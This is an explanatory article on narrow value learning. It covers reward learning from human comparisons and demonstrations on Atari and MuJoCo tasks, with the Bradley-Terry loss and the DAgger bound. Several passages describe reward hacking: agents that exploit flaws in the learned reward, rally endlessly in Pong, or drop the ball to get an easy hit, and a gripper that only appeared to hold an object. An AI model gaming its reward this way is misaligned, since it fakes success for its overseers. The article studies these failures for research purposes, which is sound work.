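# Narrow value learning experiments on bounded tasks

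## What is narrow value learning, and why is it studied on bounded tasks?

Narrow value learning means getting an AI system to do what a person wants within a limited domain, such as playing a single video game, carrying a cup across a table with a robot arm, or summarising short texts, without learning that person's values as a whole. People teach the system by showing it what to do, judging its attempts, or stepping in when it goes wrong. Researchers contrast this with ambitious value learning, a far more demanding project that aims to describe human values well enough to judge situations nobody has met. Nearly all of the experimental work is on narrow value learning.

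The need for it comes from the difficulty of writing down what one wants. Take a backflip. Anyone who watches a simulated one-legged robot can tell whether it has just done one, but the software that trains the robot has no picture of a flip to go by, only a list of numbers for heights, angles and speeds. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the AI company's researchers printed the formula they wrote by hand to score the robot's movements. In words, it comes to this:

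score = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward drift)

The formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, and rewards it more when the robot is high up and its motors are working with the movement of its joints. It doesn't explicitly require the robot to leave the ground, rotate fully or land upright. The hope was that these rewards would still produce a flip, and they did. But the formula took two hours to write, and OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip of a robot that learned from a person's choices between video clips.

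### Rewards, policies and reward models

The backflip formula is a reward function, which is used in reinforcement learning, a method that *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes as learning by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a physics simulator. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels on the screen, the angles of its joints) and sends back an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. In the standard set-up, the environment also returns a numerical reward. The policy starts out more or less random, and the training algorithm adjusts it over many attempts so that the total reward goes up.

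Designers don't tell the agent how to do the task. They describe what they want only through the reward function, so the agent has no reason to do anything they leave out of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks that are hard to write a reward function for. A designer would have to define a clean table as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation is possible, but training on it will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

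A person could hand out the rewards instead of the formula, but this is unworkable at scale because agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers usually get around this by fitting a reward model, in practice mostly a neural network, to a modest amount of human feedback and using it in place of the written reward function. The person judges a small sample of behaviour, the model predicts how they would have judged the rest, and the agent trains on the predictions. Leike and colleagues stress that this separates learning the goal from learning how to reach it.

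Some methods do not use a reward. In behavioural cloning, a person performs the task, and the system uses supervised learning to copy the action the person took in each observed situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations but looks for a reward function that would explain them. This difference affects what counts as "value learning".

### Two definitions that do not quite coincide

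Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip, distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning in an essay called *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner picks up a person's subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. For example, it learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors. It does not pursue very different short-term goals on the grounds that they would better serve the person's deeper values.

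Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a definition in 2019 based on the system's behaviour instead of what it represents internally. He defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to generalise to novel circumstances. Shah also treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A program that works out what food somebody likes is very narrow, while one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is very general. A system that behaved well on every possible input would have achieved something close to ambitious value learning.

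Christiano defines narrow value learning by the kind of goal learned, and Shah by the range of situations in which the system behaves well. A commenter on Shah's definition noted that the two differ on behavioural cloning. A system that merely copies actions can behave well in its domain, which satisfies Shah's definition, but it need not have learned any subgoals, which Christiano's seems to require. Shah agreed that his definition includes behavioural cloning. He was unsure that Christiano's excludes it, because he thought a clone good enough to work effectively in a domain would have had to learn instrumental goals. He had reused the term deliberately and regarded the definitions as two ways of describing the same thing.

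His reply is plausible for a very capable imitator of a complicated job but less convincing for a small imitator. A program that maps a camera image to a steering angle can stay on the road without containing anything one would call a subgoal. Conversely, a system that correctly inferred that its user wants a meeting on Tuesday but then botched the booking would count as narrow learning under Christiano's definition and as a failure under Shah's. Some of Christiano's instrumental goals are also very broad, such as remaining in control of the AI systems one deploys. Shah's definition fits experiments more directly because they score what an agent does. A high score on a familiar task does not establish whether the agent has also learned a subgoal.

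Ambitious value learning is easier to define. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes it as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes or histories, that captures what humans care about. A system that maximised this function more capably than people can would make the world better for them than they could themselves. Christiano describes such a system as able to act independently of people. If the user died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. The system would need answers even where people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as on which creatures matter. Because it is supposed to exceed people rather than just copy them well, it must also be able to distinguish what they value from what they do by mistake.

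### One formula for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

The experiments rely on three main kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a record of a person performing the task. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two behaviours is better. A correction is a change the person makes to what the agent is doing, for instance by pushing a robot's arm aside or taking over the controls. Researchers built separate methods for these for years, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers all three.

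Their idea is to treat every piece of feedback as a choice. The person had a set of options $C$, whether or not anyone laid it out for them, and picked one option $c$ that was roughly the best by the reward function $r$ they have in mind. The probability of that pick is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward scaled by $\beta$, so better options are more likely to be chosen, and slightly better ones only slightly more likely. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person picks at random when $\beta = 0$, takes the better option about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, and takes it more than 99% of the time when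 $\beta = 5$. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of every alternative.

A learner uses the formula in reverse. It starts from the person's choice and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which reward functions could have led to it. Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: walking on the rug lowers its owner's reward by one unit, or raises it by one unit. The owner, with $\beta = 1$, chooses a path around the rug over an otherwise identical path across it. The robot's confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%, and a second, independent choice of the same kind raises it to 88%.

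The kinds of feedback differ in their option sets. For a comparison, the option set is explicit and contains only the two behaviours shown. With $\beta$ set to 1, this is the basic model that Christiano and colleagues fitted to people's judgments of clips.

For a demonstration, the set contains every trajectory (a whole sequence of observations and actions) that the person could have produced. The set is never listed explicitly, but the learner assumes that the person searched it and found a trajectory near the best. A demonstration is therefore very informative, because the person chose it over a huge number of alternatives. That number also makes the sum in the denominator intractable in most real problems, so practical methods approximate it.

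A correction to a robot arm is the least obvious case. The options are all the pushes, of any size or direction, that the person could have given at that moment. Reward is defined over trajectories, so a push has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues therefore use a rule, which they call grounding, to turn each option into robot behaviour. For a push, the rule smoothly bends the robot's planned path to pass through the point where the person pushed the arm, keeping the endpoints fixed. The learner then compares this path with the paths other pushes would have produced.

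Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a small grid to reach a goal, with a rug in the way. The robot's unknown reward has three parts, for avoiding the rug, keeping clean and reaching the goal. In the version with hard constraints, comparing a path over the rug with a path around it rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration also rules out reward functions under which reaching the goal is bad, because some of the trajectories the person didn't choose never reached it. A correction is more informative than the comparison and nearly as informative as the demonstration, but it gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path ends there.

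Each piece of feedback yields a probability, so a learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which kind to request, demonstrations were best early on, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

The formula's assumptions can fail. An implicit option set has to be guessed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse. If a person demonstrates a task with a stiff joystick that cannot make tight turns, a learner that assumes every trajectory was available will infer that the person prefers wide turns. The formula also allows only one kind of human error. As long as $\beta$ is above zero, the better option is always more likely to be chosen, so mistakes are noise that averages out over many choices. Someone who reliably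 prefers the worse option, perhaps because it looks better on video, violates this assumption, and more data from that person will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why researchers choose bounded tasks

A bounded task has a limited setting and a short horizon, and a person can usually recognise success. Atari games and simulated walking robots are the standard examples. Researchers use them partly because people can give feedback quickly and at little expense. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips one to two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. According to Leike and colleagues, a person had to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments would cost about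 $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing, so making the feedback cheaper would not have saved much.

The judges can also be ordinary people. The contractors in these experiments got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and no explanation of the algorithm. This works because a second or two of video is often enough to see whether a robot is making progress. People can also judge tasks they can't demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. A short clip can't show them how someone's next ten years should go.

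Bounded tasks also let researchers check how well the agent has learned. Games and simulators have a built-in score, which serves as the true reward. Researchers can hide this score from the agent, train the agent on human feedback alone, and then use the score to measure how well it did. They can also use the score to build a simulated teacher, a program that answers the agent's queries instantly and doesn't have to be paid.

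Hiding the score from the agent takes some care. In the standard versions of several simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and instead added a penalty to the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. They also removed the true reward's deduction for using large forces at the joints, because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. The score used to evaluate the agent was therefore partly adjusted to match what a viewer can judge.

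The larger limitation is that a true reward exists only for tasks where somebody has already written one, and on those tasks nobody needed to learn the reward from people. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method is useful in practice for tasks that have no such reward. The backflip was one of these, and they could evaluate it only by watching.

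## How can an agent learn a task from comparisons of its behaviour?

The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons of two clips each, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice in the background, in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the person saw about 45 minutes of this practice, or roughly 1%.

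Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the method, but its basic idea was older. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 inferring an agent's objective from judgments of which behaviour is better. The early systems handled small problems. The closest predecessors that Christiano and colleagues name asked people to compare whole trajectories, worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom (four independent ways to move), and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen beforehand. Another early system, TAMER, learned from a person's ratings on much simpler tasks.

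Work in 2017 scaled this approach up to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games presented as raw pixels, using a neural network that had to learn its own features. It needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared clips instead of whole trajectories.

### Acting, asking and fitting at the same time

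The system has two trainable parts, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. **Act.** The policy plays the game or moves the robot. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. **Query.** The system cuts clips out of this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person answers that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they tie, or it's impossible to tell.
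3. **Fit.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's answers.

The three processes run without waiting for each other. The first sends clips to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. The policy therefore trains on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before. Both were policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions to increase reward. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots.

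They also asked more questions early on. Clips of an untrained policy moving at random supplied a quarter of all comparisons for the robots and the first 500 for the Atari games. After that they asked less and less often, with the rate falling by about half as the agent's total steps doubled. The reward model needs enough early answers to guide the policy, and some later ones because a better policy reaches situations that random movement never produced. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on its first answers before the policy began learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would settle irreversibly into bad behaviour while its rewards were still meaningless.

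### From a choice between clips to a reward at every step

A person judges a clip as a whole, but the policy needs a reward for each step. The method connects the two by adding up. Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward model's output for the observation and action at step $t$, and let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the sums of these outputs over the first and second clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

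$$\hat P = \frac{\exp(\hat R_1)}{\exp(\hat R_1) + \exp(\hat R_2)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a method published in 1952 for working out scores from pairwise comparisons. It is also the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues with two options and $\beta = 1$. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here too, only the gap between the sums matters, so sums of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as sums of 102 and 101.

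Take Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of coloured blocks. Suppose the reward model currently gives one unit for each block broken and nothing for anything else. The first clip shows two blocks breaking and the second shows one, so the sums are 2 and 1, and

$$\hat P = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.731$$

Christiano and colleagues then allowed for slips. They assumed that 10% of the time the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. In a follow-up study that reused most of the reward model's design, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, wrote the adjustment out as

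$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

which lowers the prediction in the example from 0.731 to 0.708.

The person now answers, and the training algorithm measures how badly the reward model predicted it. The measure is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \ln \hat P_e - \mu_2 \ln (1 - \hat P_e)$$

where $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The system discards pairs that the person couldn't judge. If the person agrees with the model and picks the clip with two broken blocks, the loss is $-\ln 0.708 \approx 0.35$. If they pick the other clip, it is $-\ln 0.292 \approx 1.23$. A tie costs 0.79. Fitting the reward model means changing its weights to bring the total loss down, which raises the rewards of steps in clips that people chose and lowers the rewards of steps in clips they passed over.

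The error term matters most when the reward model rates the two clips very differently. Suppose it rates one clip 10 units above the other, and the person hits the wrong arrow key. Without the error term, this answer would add about 10 to the loss, and about one more for every further unit of difference. With the term, the predicted probability of any answer can't fall below 0.05, so a single answer can't add more than $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The loss is also almost flat at that point, so the mistake barely changes the weights. The drawback is that a correct answer also barely changes them when the reward model rates the wrong clip far higher.

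The assumption that 10% of answers are random was about right. Half of random answers are correct by luck, so the assumption implies that 5% of answers are wrong, and Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among the people in their own experiments.

A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip the person liked, so this has to be inferred from many comparisons. If the person usually prefers clips in which a block breaks, whatever else happens in them, the reward model can fit the answers most easily by assigning reward to the moments when blocks break. Adding up the rewards for each step with equal weight assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip the good thing happens, which is reasonable for a clip of a second or two.

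Comparisons are much worse at conveying how big a reward is. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, someone comparing a reward of 10 with a reward of 11 gives the same answer as someone comparing 10 with 100. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other comparisons that link the two rewards through ones in between. In principle, a human teacher's answers also give some information about the size of the difference, because people are less consistent when two rewards are close, but the answers of a simulated teacher that never errs do not.

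The formula also does not fix the zero point of the rewards, because adding a constant to every step changes both sums equally. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the policy. This step can decide whether training works. Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced the method as a side project, reported in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) that his agents failed to learn for a couple of months because he had normalised the rewards and the pixel data incorrectly. Throughout that time, his reward model predicted the answers well.

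### Choosing which clips to show

Human time was scarce, so Christiano and colleagues tried to ask only useful questions. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, so each model saw some comparisons several times and others never. The policy trained on the average of the three models' normalised outputs. To guard against memorising, they held back a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data from each model and tested its predictions on that data.

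The spread of the three models' predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the answer for every pair, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the person sees the pair, and their answer will contradict at least one of the predictions. If all three models give it a 0.5 chance, the person doesn't see the pair, because the predictions don't vary even though each model rates the two clips as equally likely to win.

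Choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of models disagrees most is sensible in theory, but the evidence for it is poor. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice in their Atari experiments and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed training. Rahtz was also more likely to succeed with random pairs. In the notes to his code, he suggests an explanation he didn't test, that the models often disagree about strange clips, and asking too many questions about these may leave too few for the situations the agent meets most often.

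### Keeping the answer off the screen

Atari games show the score on the screen, so a reward model that takes in pixels could learn to read it. The experiment would then measure digit recognition instead of learning from comparisons. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

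The signal that a life or the game is over leaks information about the task more subtly, as early endings do in the robot tasks. The researchers withheld it, so each game appeared to the agent as one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the simulated teacher instead counted the end of a game as a penalty.

Closing this leak also changed the games. Ibarz and colleagues used the same arrangement, and their agents never learned to bring the submarine up for air in Seaquest. The penalty for ending the game was smaller than the reward from the extra time spent shooting, so the agent did better by letting the submarine run out of air. Low scores on such a game partly reflect the experimental design.

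### Eight simulated robots

The first set of experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two, the agent balances a single or double pendulum. In another, it reaches for a target with an arm, and in the other five it moves a jointed body to the right. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on 700 comparisons from a person, some on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, and some directly on the true reward. They scored all the agents by the true reward.

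The researchers told the contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, movement to the right came first and height was the tiebreaker. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. Because the researchers chose these goals, the experiment tests whether people can convey a written goal to an agent through hundreds of comparisons, not whether the agent can find out what the contractors themselves wanted.

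With 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human comparisons were usually a little less effective than simulated ones. Depending on the task, getting the same result took anywhere from an equal number of human comparisons to twice as many.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is surprising because the comparisons contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A reward model tends to reward anything that usually comes before success, so the agent gets rewarded earlier. The conference version of the paper adds two other possible explanations: the relative scale of the rewards may have changed, or the bonus for varying actions may have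 had a different effect. They didn't determine which explanation was correct.

On the Ant task, human comparisons worked clearly better than simulated ones. The researchers attributed this to the instruction to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Rewarding a useful intermediate step like this is called reward shaping. The true reward already included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than people's judgments.

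Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five. For two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the human feedback because time was short. Runs of this kind vary a great deal. On a toy task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, Rahtz repeated a run that had worked, and the same settings succeeded in only one run out of three. The overall finding is fairly safe because the results on all eight tasks agree, but the Ant result is only suggestive because it comes from one run.

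### Seven Atari games

The games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Contractors first played the game for five minutes, because it's often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip, and to give the agent no credit for having more lives left or having reached a later level.

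Even with a simulated teacher, the results were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually got near that level. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it.

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often the results were similar to those from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to mistakes, contractors judging the same run by different standards, or an uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the comparisons in a few parts of the game.

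Descriptions of the failures differ. Leike and colleagues wrote in their account of the project that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports a Breakout score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, and calls this substantial improvement. Those scores come from the simulated teacher, which may explain the disagreement. For scale, the expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues averaged 38 points in Breakout, and an agent that learned from those demonstrations and the true reward scored 310.

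Using human teachers made a large difference in two games, lowering the score in Qbert and raising it in Enduro. A later comparison by Ibarz and colleagues helps explain why. They repeated six of the games with a different learning algorithm, deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and mostly takes the best one, and published the scores next to those from 2017. All the numbers below come from simulated teachers.

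| Game | A2C, 3,300 comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | A2C, 5,500 comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | DQN, 3,400 comparisons (Ibarz and colleagues) | DQN, 6,800 comparisons (Ibarz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
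| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The A2C agent reached 13,000 points when trained on 5,500 simulated comparisons, but it never learned to beat the first level when trained on 5,500 human comparisons. The learning algorithm and the number of comparisons were the same, so the problem was probably the human answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human choices failed to capture fine distinctions over short stretches of play, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. A model trained on simulated choices captured them.

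Enduro gave the opposite result. The player scores by overtaking cars, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never overtakes one. The A2C agent scored nothing with a simulated teacher. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the agent they taught could learn before it first overtook a car, and it eventually scored well above A2C trained on the true reward. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman.

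But DQN scored 1,400 to 1,600 in Enduro with only simulated comparisons. The two set-ups differ in other details too, but the simulated comparisons seem to have contained enough information, and A2C explored too poorly to use it. Christiano and colleagues say that their human-taught agent did about as well as DQN, so the human judgments probably made up for A2C's poor exploration.

This kind of help is not reliable either. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, the human teachers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

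### Behaviours for which no score exists

Christiano and colleagues also tried three tasks that have no true reward:

- **Backflips.** Hopper's 900 comparisons taught it to do a flip, land upright and repeat.
- **Running on one leg.** Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, learned from 800 comparisons, in under an hour of human time, to move forward while standing on one leg.
- **Keeping level with traffic.** An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

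These results are the most memorable in the paper but the least rigorous. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the results don't show that an outsider could have taught the same behaviours. They also judged the outcome themselves, by eye, and published videos instead of a success rate. Judging by eye can mislead, as in OpenAI's own example of a gripper that only appeared to hold an object.

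OpenAI also produced a backflip with a handwritten reward function, but learning from comparisons produced a better-looking one and took less than half the human time. The paper therefore overstates its case when it describes the new behaviours, including the backflip, as ones for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

Rahtz, an outsider, eventually reproduced one of the three. He used his own comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars, which took about two and a half hours, including the time he spent answering. He used a version of the game with a time limit so that the weather, and therefore the background, never changed. He noticed that his answers had eventually covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so the reward model may simply have memorised which positions he liked. If so, success on a task this small is weak evidence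 of how a reward model would behave in situations that nobody has judged.

### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and retrained to find out which parts mattered. They used simulated teachers in all of these experiments, with 700 comparisons per robot task and roughly 5,500 per Atari game, so the results test the algorithm and not human teachers.

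In one test, the simulated teacher gave the total true reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though a number carries more information than a choice. The likely cause is that rewards in those tasks vary enormously in size, which makes them hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The researchers also found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently.

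In another test on the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single frames. The agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons. Comparing longer clips gives the reward model more information per comparison, though less per frame. People also need time to work out what they are looking at, and this takes most of their effort when clips are very short. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length, which was one to two seconds.

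In the most instructive test, the agents learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning, from the untrained policy. They did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and rallied endlessly with the opponent, repeating the same sequence of shots.

In Pong, a simplified version of table tennis, a player gains a point for getting the ball past the opponent and loses one for missing it. An untrained player mostly misses, so clips of its play are likely to contain many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model fitted to these clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning. The policy trained on that reward model then gets good at never missing, which produces long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that because such rallies were rare in the original clips, the reward model can overestimate their value and rate hitting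 the ball back and forth above winning or losing the point. Rahtz may have seen the beginnings of this in his Pong experiments, where the learned reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball.

The simulated teacher's comparisons were all accurate, but they were about behaviour that the agent no longer produced. If the teacher keeps comparing clips during training, the rallies appear among them, the teacher prefers a clip of a won point to one of a rally, and that comparison corrects the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that, in general, feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Experiments by Ibarz and colleagues support this conclusion, because agents kept exploiting errors in the reward model only when the researchers had frozen it.

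Rahtz's reproduction serves as a rough ablation. He left out the ensemble, the choice of clips by disagreement, the gradual slowing of questions, most of the protection against memorising and the 10% error term, and his agents still learned Pong from a simulated teacher and Enduro from him. He dropped the error term because he couldn't see how to add it in a way that would change the training. The version that Ibarz and colleagues wrote out does change it, because it flattens the loss for confident predictions. Rahtz's results suggest that the core of the method is just comparing clips, fitting summed rewards to the answers and continuing to ask, though two games don't show that the omitted parts are useless.

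### What has replaced the 2017 algorithms

That core is still in use, but most of the rest of the method has changed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) presents the same pairwise formula as the standard way to fit a reward model, and names proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, as the typical choice for training the policy. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, also kept the formula and the loss, but warned that ignoring a teacher's particular biases could lead to poor inferences.

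Query selection has attracted more new ideas. According to *PB$^2$* (2025), most methods still rely on ensembles of reward models, but the models soon become too similar for their disagreement to be of much use. It trains a varied population of policies instead, so that the clips differ more to begin with. *SENIOR* (2025) picks pairs of clips whose movements are distinct enough for a person to compare easily. Cercola and colleagues keep a single reward model and estimate the uncertainty of only its final layer, which takes much less computation than estimating it for the whole network. They choose pairs partly to reduce that uncertainty and partly to refine the ranking of the best candidates.

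A more radical change is to drop the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues report that hardly anyone did this for a long time, and that interest has revived mainly for language models. Keeping a separate reward model has practical advantages because researchers can test it on its own and the agent can use it to practise on behaviour that nobody has judged.

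## What can an agent learn from demonstrations, and how can it do better than the demonstrator?

A choice between two clips carries about one bit of information, so even a person who answers 750 questions an hour supplies only a few hundred bits in that time. Ibarz and colleagues gave this as one reason to add demonstrations. Another is that an agent exploring at random may never reach anything worth comparing. In a few minutes, a demonstration records thousands of decisions by someone who already knows where to go. But the person must be able to do the task, and an agent that only imitates them will rarely do it better.

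### Why small copying errors add up

Because behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning, it needs no reward or practice. For instance, one lap of a kart-racing game gives about 1,000 training examples, each pairing a screen image with the expert's joystick position.

Supervised learning assumes the test examples resemble the training examples, but a learner that steers a kart changes what it will see next. If it drifts slightly to the left, it sees the track from an angle that the expert's recordings don't contain. Its next prediction is then likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

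Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a bound on the damage, using a result that two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's chance of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

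$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the learner would make $T\epsilon = 0.1$ mistakes on average. Doubling the length of the task doubles that figure to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40. At an error rate of 1%, the bound for 100 steps is 100, which is the maximum possible cost of the task, so the bound guarantees nothing.

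The square arises because one mistake can spoil every step after it. If the first wrong turn takes the kart off the road for good, a mistake on the first step ruins 100 steps, one on the second ruins 99, and so on. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the kart spends about 4.9 steps off the road on average, and with an error rate of 1% it spends about 37. Mistakes do less damage than this on many tasks, but Ross and colleagues point out that on some the damage does grow with the square of the task's length.

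### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Their remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with this policy, and the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches.
3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole set.
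4. After repeating the second and third steps several times, the researchers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant situations.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant that doesn't grow with the task length $T$. $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 3$ and an error rate of one in a thousand, the growing term for 100 steps is 0.3. But if one mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with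 $T^2$. The learner's own situations may also be harder to label correctly than the expert's, so $\epsilon_N$ can be higher than $\epsilon$.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart track floating in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. Ordinary behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

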